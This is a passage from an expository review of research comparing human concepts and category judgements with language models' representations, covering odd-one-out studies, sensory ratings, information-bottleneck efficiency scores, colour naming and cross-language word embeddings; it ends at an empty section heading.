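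The main collection of human answers contains 4.7 million judgements of photographs of 1,854 objects. They came from 12,340 participants, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). People often disagree, for example about a knife, a table and a candelabra. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that, because of this disagreement, even the best possible predictor would match an individual's choice only about 67% of the time. Guessing would match it 33% of the time.

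Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected another 4.7 million choices from each of two models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, while GPT-3.5, which can't process images, received written descriptions of them. The researchers then gave each object a list of weights, none of them negative, on a set of dimensions. For objects i, j and k, the predicted probability that k is the odd one out is

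P(k) = exp(i · j) / [exp(i · j) + exp(i · k) + exp(j · k)]

where exp(x) is about 2.718 to the power x. A program adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible.

Suppose the only dimensions are food and drink, with tomato = (2, 0), milk = (1, 1), wine = (1, 2) and table = (0, 0). If the third object is the table, the tomato and the milk have a 79% probability of being chosen as the most similar pair. If it is wine, this drops to 21%, and the tomato becomes the most likely odd one out. The vectors for the tomato and the milk are the same in both cases, so fixed vectors can produce judgements that depend on context.

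Du and colleagues used 66 dimensions, the number that earlier research had found for people. The table shows how well these weights predicted choices not used to fit them, and how often they put an object in the correct category out of 18. Guessing would get the category right about 10% of the time.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
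| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the possible improvement over guessing | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Objects put in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The first three rows measure how well 66 numbers per object summarise the choices of each model or of the human participants, not how closely the models agree with people. The summary works well for all three, but best for people.

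The dimensions themselves are better evidence of agreement. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport. Only people had separate dimensions for white, red, black, tubular things and round things. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, which people may treat as parts of broader ones. GPT-3.5 had no photographs, so colour and shape unsurprisingly mattered less to its choices. But they were also less prominent for Gemini, although some of its dimensions concerned colour and flatness.

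Du and colleagues also report that the models' dimensions corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places, which extends the match beyond what people say. However, almost any description that separates people from other things would fit a region that responds to faces, so the result is better evidence for shared broad categories than for shared detail.

### Answers and internal vectors

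The choices of GPT-3.5 and Gemini are answers to questions, so they don't directly show how the models' vectors are arranged. Du and colleagues compared both choices and vectors with human judgements of 48 objects, using two models whose internal vectors are public. Each figure below is a correlation between two sets of similarities.

| | Llama 3.1 (text only) | Qwen2-VL (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
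| Model's answers and human judgements | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of vectors and human judgements | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Model's answers and cosine similarity of its vectors | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Qwen2-VL's answers were much closer to human judgements than its vectors were. This may be because the model processes the three objects together when it answers, and can use whichever features distinguish them. Cosine similarity instead treats every direction in the vector space alike, including those irrelevant to the comparison. Semantic projection improved the match for GloVe by selecting a relevant direction. Another possibility is that later training taught the model to answer as people do without rearranging its vectors to match. The correlations are consistent with either explanation.

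The second row of the table matters most for the question about word clusters. The models' vectors share some structure with human judgements, but a correlation of 0.42 or 0.49 means that one accounts for only about a fifth or a quarter of the variation in the other. Studies that rely on models' answers, which include most studies of closed models, can make the clusters look more human than they are.

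The match also depends on the task used to measure it. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares similarities estimated from GPT-3's judgements of triplets with three human measures. GPT-3's similarities accounted for 82% of the variation in human similarities when people listed the features of each thing, 80% when people judged triplets, and 69% when people rated pairs. These figures are high, but the paper's main claim is that different tasks reveal a consistent structure in people and a much less consistent one in models. Flan-XXL, a Google language model, did not reliably separate living from non-living things when it rated pairs.

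If a model's answers came from one stable set of concepts, the same structure should appear in every task. But a model could also score well on every task without such a structure, by imitating typical human answers to each kind of question. The models tested are now several generations old, so newer ones may be more consistent. Comparing their structure across tasks would still be useful, because a high score on one task doesn't show that the same structure appears in others.

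### Senses and movement

Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,442 words, including abstract ones such as "justice" as well as names of objects. The human ratings came from two surveys with 829 and 3,500 participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images.

Seven features were not directly about the senses or movement. They included how pleasant a word is, how exciting it is and how easily one can imagine what it refers to. Six others measured how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as smell or touch. The last five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

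Xu and colleagues compared how closely models agreed with individual people to how closely individuals agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

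Only GPT-4 had any successes on the sensory and motor features. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported each model's correlations with average human ratings. The median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on features that were neither sensory nor motor, and 0.35 and 0.57 on the sensory and motor features.

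A model can agree with people's ratings more closely than two people agree with each other, simply by reporting the consensus. Suppose every person's rating is a shared opinion plus an equal amount of personal variation. Two people's ratings would then correlate at 0.5, but the shared opinion alone would correlate at about 0.71 with each person's ratings. The sample prompt that Xu and colleagues published asks how exciting "human beings think each word is", which invites a model to report the consensus. A good score shows that a model can predict human ratings, which doesn't require it to represent the words as people do.

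They also compared how the ratings arrange words relative to one another. For example, pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. The two OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but much less well on motor features. The two Google models did much worse on both sensory and motor features than on non-sensory ones.

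Training on images may help models match human judgements about the senses. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely related to vision, and how closely a feature related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways, few of which OpenAI has made public. A cleaner test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without images.

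Xu and colleagues suggest that the weakness on motor features may arise because people seldom write about how they move, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body. Either way, the weakness is poor evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. How much people use their torso to experience a flower depends on human bodies as well as on flowers, and a mind with no torso could understand flowers well without knowing this.

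The same reasoning makes some of the successes weaker evidence for the hypothesis. The models matched human ratings best on how pleasant a word is, with correlations of about 0.9 for both OpenAI models. Pleasantness depends on human tastes, so a model could learn the rating for "flower" by reading a lot of human writing, while an alien botanist would have no reason to get it right.

Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychological experiments, in which participants list the properties of a concept, on 21 models, including some of the most advanced. People often mention bodily feelings, emotions and social situations when they describe abstract concepts such as "freedom". The models' answers differed from people's consistently and by a large margin.

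The study also used sparse autoencoders to examine Google's Gemma models, and found internal features related to sensation, inner states and social life. A model may therefore have information about these aspects of a concept but leave them out of its answer. Gemma's internal features suggest more similarity to people than its answers do, whereas Qwen2-VL's answers were more human than the distances between its vectors, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

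### Which human judgements should models match?

People's judgements about meaning also vary with the question. *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of building word vectors. The first used how words occur together in large collections of text. The second used word associations, which are the words people give when asked what another word brings to mind.

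De Deyne and colleagues expected word associations to contain some knowledge from the senses and emotions that text leaves out. For example, a writer rarely needs to mention that a banana is yellow, because readers know it, but someone asked for associations with "banana" may well say "yellow", because they are drawing on what they have seen.

To check this, they added visual information from pictures and emotional information about how positive and exciting each word is to the vectors. If a set of vectors already contained this information, adding it should make little difference. They then tested how well each version predicted human judgements. In one study, people chose the most closely related pair from three words, such as "rose", "tulip" and "daffodil". In another, people rated how similar pairs of words were.

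The extra information improved the match with people for both concrete and abstract words, and it helped the text vectors more than the association vectors. So text omits part of what people use to judge meaning, and word associations capture some of what is missing. A model that matches text statistics perfectly could still differ from human judgements. The size of the gap will also depend on whether researchers compare the model with word associations or similarity ratings.

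Many standard tests use distant pairs, such as an apple and a tree, for which models' predictions correlate highly with human ratings. Correlations have been much lower for harder comparisons between things of the same kind, such as apples and pears. Adding pictures and emotions helped most with these close comparisons. The lower correlations are consistent with the models' weak match with human ratings of typicality.

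De Deyne and colleagues cite 2017 brain research by Wang and co-authors suggesting that abstract words do not depend on text alone, even though nobody can see or touch an opinion. The main pattern of brain activity for abstract words was related to people's ratings of experience, especially of how positive or negative a word is, but not to text-based vectors. This is consistent with the benefit of adding emotional information and with the gap that *The Grounding Gap* reports in descriptions of abstract concepts.

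### Does agreement show that a model has concepts?

Lake and Murphy accept that language models predict fairly well which words people find similar. But they object that judging similarity is a small part of what people do with meanings. People also describe what they see and act on what they hear, which takes more than knowing that "knife" is similar to "fork". For example, someone who says "That knife is dirty" at dinner has recognised the knife and noticed the food on it, and a listener may take the remark as a request and fetch a clean knife. Similarly, a warning to watch out for a car only helps someone who knows what cars look like and where they go, and so steps back onto the pavement.

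They think the models of 2021 were tied too closely to patterns in text and too loosely to what speakers want and believe. They argue against the claim that models represent meanings as people do, and they find the stronger claim that models learn meanings as people do even less plausible. Agreement on ratings can't establish that people and models share an abstraction process, which is closer to the stronger claim.

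The best reply comes from a different theory of meaning, which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied to language models in 2022. On this theory, a concept gets much of its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. Understanding "buy", for example, requires knowing how it relates to "sell", "own" and "money". People can have concepts of electrons or distant ancestors without having seen either, so not every concept depends on perceiving examples. If this theory is right, the relations between a model's internal states could amount to a large part of meaning, even though the model has no body.

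The results from semantic projection support this reply, because they show that word vectors contain more relations than overall similarity. But Grand and colleagues chose the scales. A swimmer who sees an alligator knows without being told that danger matters more than size, whereas GloVe is a fixed set of word vectors and can't select the scale that matters in a given situation.

Newer models have weakened some parts of the objection more than others. Multimodal models can describe photographs, so their words are connected to images as well as to other words. Language models also follow instructions, which the rating and odd-one-out studies relied on. They can explain a new phrase such as "apartment dog" and use a fact from early in a conversation to answer a later question. The experiments on belief states showed that a model's internal vectors can change with new evidence much as an ideal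 observer's beliefs would.

The part about goals is harder to assess. Software agents built on language models can carry out tasks that people set, so their output can depend on a goal. But in Lake and Murphy's account, people choose words to express their own desires and beliefs, and an agent's success at a task doesn't show that it does this.

Even where newer models have the abilities that Lake and Murphy asked for, those abilities don't make a similarity score evidence of concepts. A model might correctly describe a dirty knife using computations that have little to do with the cluster containing "knife", "fork" and "spoon". To answer the objection fully, researchers would have to show that the model describes the knife using the same representations that match human ratings.

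## Do people and models trade detail for simplicity in the same way?

Two papers presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, use the information bottleneck to study the trade-off between detail and simplicity, but they count different things as lost detail. They seem to contradict each other about how efficiently people make this trade-off. Shani and colleagues describe human categories as inefficient compared with the clusters in language models, while Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, start from evidence that human colour words are almost as efficient as possible.

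### Scoring categories by their spread

Besides measuring how well models match human categories and typicality ratings, Shani and colleagues gave each grouping a score for how well it balances detail against simplicity:

L = I(X;C) + β × (1/N) Σ n σ²

X is an item, such as "robin", and C is its group. The first term is the number of bits the group provides about the item, which acts as a penalty for having many categories. In the second term, N is the total number of items, n is the number in one group, and σ² is the average squared distance between that group's vectors and their centre. Summed over all the groups, this term measures how spread out the items are within their groups. A lower L is better.

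If every item has its own group, the spread is zero, but the first term is about 10 bits for 1,049 items. If all the items share one group, the first term is zero and the spread is as large as it can be.

With β set to 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively than people. They suggest that human categories look wasteful because people need them for flexible generalisation and causal reasoning as well as compact storage.

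### Differences between models

Agreement with human categories depended more on a model's type than on its size. BERT is an encoder, which builds a word's vector from the words on both sides of it, while most chatbots are based on decoders, which use only the words that come before. The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), reached an AMI of 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Encoders also did better than decoders when the model families had matched training data, so differences in data probably don't explain their lead.

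The models' training task may be part of the explanation. A decoder's vector for "robin" has to help predict what comes after "robin", which isn't quite the same as representing what a robin is. Shani and colleagues got the contextual vectors by putting each item into the sentence "This is a ___.", which gives a decoder very little context.

The agreement is less certain for static embeddings than for contextual ones. An appendix gives separate static scores for the three sets of psychological data, and these are far below the overall average of about 0.45. BERT's larger version scores between 0.16 and 0.27, and Llama 3 8B between 0.02 and 0.04. It isn't clear how to reconcile these scores with the average.

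The next table shows how well some of the models matched human typicality ratings. The "best layer" is the one whose clusters agreed most with human categories.

| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large, static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
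| Llama 3 70B, static | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Word2vec, from 2013, matched human typicality ratings better than a model with 70 billion parameters. For both BERT and Llama, the layer that separated categories best matched the ratings less well than the static embeddings did. A layer can separate birds from furniture by moving all the birds closer together, which may remove some of the difference between a robin and a penguin. The highest correlation, 0.53 on the 1973 ratings, came from the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match captions with pictures.

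These results depend on cosine similarity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) re-examines the typicality result with a different measure, the overlap between the sets of sparse-autoencoder features active for different words.

Shani and colleagues also followed one decoder, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of its training. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then improved slowly until the last stage, at 557,000 steps. During the slow phase, the best clusters shifted from the 29th layer to the 23rd. The early rise fits the theories that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

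When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models agreed better with the human categories, although size had made no consistent difference in English. The researchers think small models saw too little text in those languages. Their clusters were also more compressed than in English, so a low L may sometimes reflect a lack of knowledge.

### Why human categories get a worse score

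For a given number of clusters, k-means is designed to minimise the second term of L, the spread. If it finds the best solution, no other grouping with the same number of clusters, including the human categories, can have a smaller spread. Human categories could still do better on the first term if their sizes were uneven enough.

Suppose a model represents each of six animals by a single number that reflects how often texts about the animal mention water. The robin and sparrow are at 0, the penguin is at 3, and the trout, salmon and cod are at 4. People put the penguin with the birds, but k-means puts it with the fish.

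| | Birds / fish | K-means clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Bits about the item | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spread | 1.000 | 0.125 |
| L, with β = 1 | 2.000 | 1.043 |
| Bits about whether the animal has feathers | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Bits about whether the animal swims | 0.459 | 0.918 |

By this score, the human grouping is much less efficient, because the penguin is far from the other birds in the model's space. But the human grouping provides more than twice as much information about feathers as the k-means clusters, which provide twice as much about swimming. Neither difference affects L, because L contains no outside variable that the groups should help to predict.

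The higher L of the human categories also largely reflects the imperfect agreement that Shani and colleagues had already measured. If the AMI were 1, the two groupings would be identical and have the same L. Because it is well below 1, the human categories must group some words differently from k-means, which tends to increase the categories' spread.

The calculation does not include how people represent the items. In the original experiments, people rated how well items fitted categories that psychologists had supplied, and L measures the spread of those categories in a model's vectors. One could reverse the comparison by using vectors derived from people's odd-one-out choices. K-means clusters of those vectors would have at least as small a spread as the language model's clusters, so people would appear to compress more efficiently.

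The score also adds bits to squared distances, although the two have no common unit. In the example, dividing all the animals' numbers by 10 would divide the spread by 100 and leave the bits unchanged. The best grouping would then be a single group of all six animals, with an L of 0.0325, even though their relative distances would not have changed. Comparing L between two models therefore means little unless their vectors are on a common scale.

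A low L can come from lopsided clusters too. Among 13 models trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, at 1.32. Since the spread can't be negative, its cluster labels contain at most 1.32 bits, about as much as two or three groups of equal size would. It must have had very few clusters, or put most of the items into a few large ones. Llama 3 8B had almost as low a score, 1.35, while Gemma 2 9B had the highest, 2.47. But Gemma's static clusters agreed better with human categories, with an AMI of 0.13 to 0.16 compared with Llama's 0.02 to 0.04. (The agreement figures are for versions without the instruction training.)

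In word2vec, words with similar contexts have vectors that are close together, so the spread within a group partly reflects how much information about context the group loses. A more charitable reading of the result is therefore that L does have an implicit outside variable, the surrounding text, and that human categories aren't the best summary of it. That is plausible, since people use the concept of a bird to predict much more than nearby words. But almost any categories would do worse than k-means in this comparison, so only the size of the gap is informative. Random groups of the same sizes as the human categories would give a useful baseline for judging that gap.

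Shani and colleagues describe their measures as a proxy and one lens among many, and don't claim to capture human conceptual thought in full. They also found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (−0.20 across the 13 models), so even among models, a better L doesn't seem to indicate greater ability.

### Colour words and the listener

Researchers for the World Color Survey collected names for 330 coloured chips from speakers of 110 languages, all from non-industrialised societies. The languages differ in how many basic colour words they have and in which colours each word covers. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) asked whether one principle could explain these vocabularies.

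They treated a colour word as a message. A speaker sees a colour and says a word, and a listener who can't see the colour tries to work out what it was. Nobody perceives colours with perfect precision, so the theory represents what the speaker sees as a bell-shaped spread of probability over similar chips. In the information bottleneck, the word is the summary, and it should help to predict the actual colour. The vocabulary's complexity is how many bits the words preserve about the speaker's impressions. Its accuracy is how many bits they provide about the actual colour, and β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

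Suppose there are four equally common shades: light green, dark green, light blue and dark blue. Someone can always tell green from blue but mistakes light for dark, and dark for light, 40% of the time. The table compares three vocabularies this person could use.

| Words | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One for each shade | 2 | 1.029 |
| "Green" and "blue" | 1 | 1.000 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.029 |

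A listener who hears "green" or "blue" learns almost everything the speaker can reliably see. A word for each shade doubles the complexity and adds very little accuracy. "Light" and "dark" are as complex as "green" and "blue" but nearly useless, because the listener can recover so little about the colour from them. How much the listener can recover doesn't depend on how the speaker's language arranges its words.

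The greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity forms a curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real colour vocabularies lie close to this curve. Languages with more colour words lie further towards its complex end, so differences in the single setting β account for much of the variation between languages. The English colour vocabulary could therefore be more complex than another language's without being more or less efficient.

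The result seems to extend beyond colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the same theory to names for animals and manufactured objects, which are much closer than colours to the items in Shani and colleagues' data. It reports that a sequence of efficient systems captures aspects of how animal vocabularies grow more detailed.

### How models name colours

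Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 models from six families. They gave each model the sRGB values of each chip (three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue) and asked it to choose one of 14 English colour names. They then measured how close each model's vocabulary was to the curve and how similar it was to English speakers' own.

Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 produced colour categories close to those of English. Many other models matched English poorly, although they had learned from enormous amounts of English text. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and instruction training, didn't match English well. Many models without instruction training produced no coherent colour categories.

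Two of the models that failed, an instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 and a version of Qwen 2.5 that can process images, divided the colours somewhat as speakers of Mayoruna do, although the models had probably seen very little of that language. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like colour categories even when they draw the English boundaries in the wrong places.

Earlier work had found more specific similarities. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) compared language models with 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers. When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 named colors differently and divided blue into lighter and darker categories, as Russian speakers do. A general preference for simplicity can't explain why the model's color boundaries changed with the language, so it must have learned at least some of them from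 text.

Imel and Zaslavsky also followed OLMo 2 through its training. Its colour naming moved only slightly closer to English during the first stage, on up to 6 trillion tokens of text. Agreement then jumped within 1,000 steps of a second stage, which used selected material that included examples of following instructions. The model may have learned about colours from that material, or learned to answer questions about information it already had. In Shani and colleagues' study, OLMo-7B developed its clusters early. The two findings are compatible because that study measured vectors rather than answers, which the colour test measured.

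### Passing colour words from learner to learner

A model could name colours efficiently just by copying English. Imel and Zaslavsky looked for a bias that goes beyond copying by adapting a 2013 experiment in which each human volunteer learned an invented colour vocabulary from the previous volunteer's answers.

In the version for models, random colours start with meaningless names such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". The prompt gives the model six examples of each word, and the model then labels all 330 colour chips. A random sample of its answers becomes the examples for the next round, and this repeats for up to 13 rounds. The prompts never mention colour and describe the three numbers that represent each colour only as "features".

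The procedure resembles the whispering game behind the telephone theorem. Six examples per word can't determine the names of all the other colours, so the learner has to guess the rest. Over many rounds, these guesses replace the random starting vocabulary. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that if all the learners reason by Bayes' rule and start with the same expectations, such a chain eventually produces each language with the probability the learners gave it before seeing any examples. At least in this ideal case, the structure that emerges therefore reflects the learners' expectations.

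Imel and Zaslavsky ran chains with vocabularies of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 14 words. Gemini's vocabularies moved close to the efficient curve within about four rounds and covered a range of complexity similar to that of human languages. They ended up more efficient, and more similar to human languages, than the vocabularies from the human experiment. Gemma, Qwen and Llama also approached the curve, but only near its simple end. All four models compressed about equally efficiently by the theory's standard, but they kept different amounts of detail.

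In 19 of 20 chains, smaller models ended up using the same word for every colour. Such a vocabulary is perfectly efficient in a trivial sense, because it has no complexity and no accuracy. Being near the curve is therefore impressive only when a vocabulary also makes useful distinctions.

The procedure itself also makes words disappear. With 14 words, each round passes 84 of the 330 labelled chips to the next learner. A word that covers only five chips has roughly a one-in-four chance of being absent from those examples, which leaves the learner no evidence of what it means. So a simple final vocabulary doesn't necessarily show that the model is biased toward simplicity. Imel and Zaslavsky point out that the task also requires a lot of learning from examples in the prompt, and most of the models struggled with 84 examples.

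Two checks support the result for Gemini. In the first, the researchers shifted its final vocabularies around the colour circle, so that the words kept the same arrangement but applied to different hues. The shifted vocabularies were significantly less efficient and less like human ones. This test was less conclusive for the other models. In the second check, a simple program gave each colour the name of the nearest example by sRGB values. With 14 words, Gemini's vocabulary was more efficient and closer to human languages than the program's, while the open models' vocabularies were less close to human languages than the program's. So Gemini isn't just giving nearby colours the same name.

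All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between Gemini and the others may have narrowed.

### A general bias or remembered colours?

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the better models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories and aren't merely copying patterns in their training data. The made-up words rule out the simplest kind of copying, but Gemini could still have recognised the numbers as colours. Text on the web contains many colour codes next to colour names, and these codes are often written as three numbers between 0 and 1.

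Two of the paper's results make this explanation more plausible. The researchers repeated the English naming test with coordinates from CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match how different colours look to people. All four models tested, including Gemini, did worse with this format, which should have made the task easier for a model with a general ability to find good categories in any set of numbers. The researchers used only sRGB for the chains.

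The other result concerns circles that vary in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had trouble when the researchers described each circle with two numbers, which they suggest was because no online text links such numbers to what the circles look like. When they showed it pictures instead, its categories became more compact and used both size and angle. This is some evidence of a more general tendency, but the researchers tested only one model and four words, and didn't measure efficiency.

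A stronger test would transform the sRGB numbers in an unfamiliar way that keeps all the information but makes them unrecognisable as colours. If efficient, human-like vocabularies still emerged, remembered colour codes would be a poor explanation for them.

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks that had never read human text to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to the other. The resulting vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity in much the same way as human languages. This balance depended on the networks using separate symbols, like words. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on specifically human biology.

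*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2024) found that neural networks reached efficient, human-like vocabularies only when they both learned from earlier networks and communicated with each other. Gemini reached such vocabularies through iterated learning without communicating, perhaps because its training text already contained the results of people communicating about colour.

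### Two meanings of "efficient"

The claims that human categories are inefficient and that human colour words are nearly optimal can both be true, because they are about different quantities.

| | Shani and colleagues | Imel and Zaslavsky |
|---|---|---|
| What is grouped | Names of things | Colours |
| Where the human groups come from | Categories in psychology experiments | Words that speakers use |
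| What counts as lost detail | Spread within a group of vectors | Information the listener can't recover |
| What determines similarity | The model's own vectors | Human colour perception |

A cluster can be compact without being useful to a listener. In *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, Miller and Alexander (2025) grouped short Twitter biographies into between 2 and 50 clusters and had a language model name each cluster. With more clusters, the biographies within each one were more similar in the vector space, but a language model given only the names was worse at placing biographies in the right clusters. Some of this decline is unavoidable because more options make guessing harder. Even so, a measure based on spread would have favoured adding clusters even as their names became less useful for finding the right one.

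The colour measure is fairer than L because its standard of accuracy doesn't come from the tested model's own vectors. But it still depends on human vision, since it estimates which colours a speaker might confuse from CIELAB distances, which model how people see colour. An animal that sees ultraviolet would confuse different colours, so a vocabulary that is efficient for people could be inefficient for that animal. Near-optimal colour naming therefore shows that languages suit human perception well, but not that any mind would divide colours in the same way.

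The colour measure doesn't test for distant information either. It measures only how much a listener learns about the colour the speaker is looking at. A tomato's colour might count as distant information because it helps to predict how the tomato will taste next week, but its exact shade under a particular lamp probably wouldn't.

*Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* comes closer to such a test. It groups the average colours of objects in photographs by how well the groups predict what the object is, such as an apple or a banana, so the outside variable is the type of object rather than its colour. The groups somewhat resembled colour categories in natural languages, though the authors also discuss shortcomings of the method. People chose the 91 types of object, so the standard still isn't independent of human concepts.

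A fair comparison of people and language models would score both groupings on the same outside variable, with the same number of groups, and without using either side's own distances. For animals, the variable could be a physical fact that wasn't used to form the groups, such as a species' diet or lifespan. In the example of the six animals, switching between feathers and swimming reversed the result, so the test would need many such facts. The most important ones for the hypothesis are those that help predict things far from the animal itself, such as which plants grow where it lives.

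## Do the clusters come from the world or from the language people wrote?

A language model trained on sentences about robins, sparrows and wrens has learned from people who already had the concept of a bird. The three names may end up in one cluster because the animals are alike, or because the writers treated them as alike. Since people wrote all the text, we can't tell which from a match with human categories.

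Suppose someone keeps a weather diary for fifty years and writes only "wet" or "dry" each day. A program that analyzes the diary can detect real patterns in the weather, such as that wet days tend to come in runs. But it can't distinguish snow from rain, because the diarist recorded both as "wet". The patterns it finds come from the weather, but they are limited to the categories the diarist chose.

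On the convergence view, word clusters resemble human categories because both follow divisions in the world. On the copying view, the model has copied categories that people built into their language, and a different kind of learner might divide things differently. Both views predict that a model's clusters will match the categories of English speakers, so even a perfect match would favour neither, but they make different predictions about other comparisons.

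| Comparison | If the clusters come from the world | If the model copied them |
|---|---|---|
| A text model and the people who wrote the text | Similar | Similar |
| Models trained on different languages | Similar, especially for things people can perceive | Similar only where the languages draw the same distinctions |
| Text models and image models | Similar, and more so as models improve | Similar only where human choices shaped both kinds of data |
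| A text model and a learner whose data no person selected | Similar | Little more similar than chance |

Both views could also be partly right. People may have formed the concept of a bird by watching birds, and the model may have learned it from what they wrote. The cluster would then reflect the world indirectly, but it wouldn't be independent evidence that different minds arrive at the same concept.

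### Thirty-five languages

If word clusters reflected only the habits of English writers, a model trained on Thai should have different ones. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues compared 35 languages from 11 families in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023). They trained a separate word2vec model on the Wikipedia articles in each language, then used Google Translate to match a sample of 10,000 words across languages, with 1,000 from each of ten levels of concreteness, as rated by people.

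They also trained 35 models on 38,500 English essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Native speakers of each of 35 languages wrote 1,100 of the essays, all in response to the same 28 prompts. This avoids translation errors and large differences in topic. But all the writers had to use English words, so some of the agreement between them may come from English.

Lewis and her co-authors compared all 595 pairs of languages by measuring the distance between every pair of words in each language and correlating the two sets of distances. They also sorted the words into clusters with k-means, to see whether distances are more similar across languages within a cluster, such as between "earth" and "sun", or between clusters, such as between words for astronomy and words for religion.

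Languages agreed more within clusters. With ten clusters, the correlation was higher by an average of 0.058 for the essays and 0.038 for Wikipedia. These differences are small but very consistent. Judging from the published test statistic, the difference for the essays went the same way in all 595 pairs of languages. The difference also grew as the researchers divided the words into more clusters.

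The pattern is probably not caused by greater noise in the distances between unrelated words. To check this, Lewis and colleagues trained 20 models on separate parts of the Google Books collection. The distances between far-apart words varied hardly more from model to model than those between close ones.

Concrete words also varied less across languages than abstract ones. Across the ten levels of concreteness, the correlation between concreteness and agreement was 0.78 for the essays and 0.82 for Wikipedia. These correlations are much higher than they would be for single words because each level averages over many words. When the researchers mixed essays by speakers of all 35 languages and divided them into 35 new collections, concreteness no longer made any difference. They conclude that the effect comes from differences between languages. However, the mixed collections agreed almost perfectly,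 with correlations above 0.98 at every level, so there was little room for concreteness to make a difference.

An earlier study by Thompson and co-authors found no link between concreteness and agreement. In their data, words for quantity, time and kinship matched best across languages, even though these words are abstract. Lewis and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in method. Thompson's team chose words from 21 domains and compared only each word's 100 nearest neighbours, while Lewis's team sampled words at random within each level of concreteness and compared all the distances. Together, the results suggest that some abstract domains have a tight internal structure that many languages share, even if abstract words in general vary more.

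Even very basic words varied in meaning between languages. Lewis and her co-authors looked at 22 of them, including "sun", "water" and "stone", and found that for 20, languages from nearby places agreed significantly more than languages from distant ones. The effect was modest, with distance accounting for at most about 7% of the variation for any word. Differences in environment helped explain the variation for only six of the words. Neighbouring peoples often share customs as well as landscapes, and across the wider vocabulary, greater cultural differences also predicted greater differences in meaning.

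Neither the world nor linguistic convention explains the clusters on its own. Lewis and colleagues expected words for foods or parts of the body to form similar clusters in Igbo and Japanese, partly because Rosch had observed that feathers, wings and beaks tend to occur together in the world, whatever people call them. Convention alone would not explain that similarity. But the relations between clusters depend much more on the language. Local customs, stories or even historical accidents may influence whether writing about the family tends to lead to health, tragedy or injustice. A word with two unrelated meanings can also pull the words associated with one meaning closer to those associated with the other.

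So the evidence for universal concepts is stronger for how concepts relate within a domain than for how domains relate to each other. It also can't show whether the shared clusters come from the world or from human nature. Speakers of all 35 languages have similar eyes, hands and needs, and Lewis and her co-authors suggest that concrete words vary less because speakers share the same senses. A learner with different senses might not form the clusters these languages share.

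### Colours that nobody has seen

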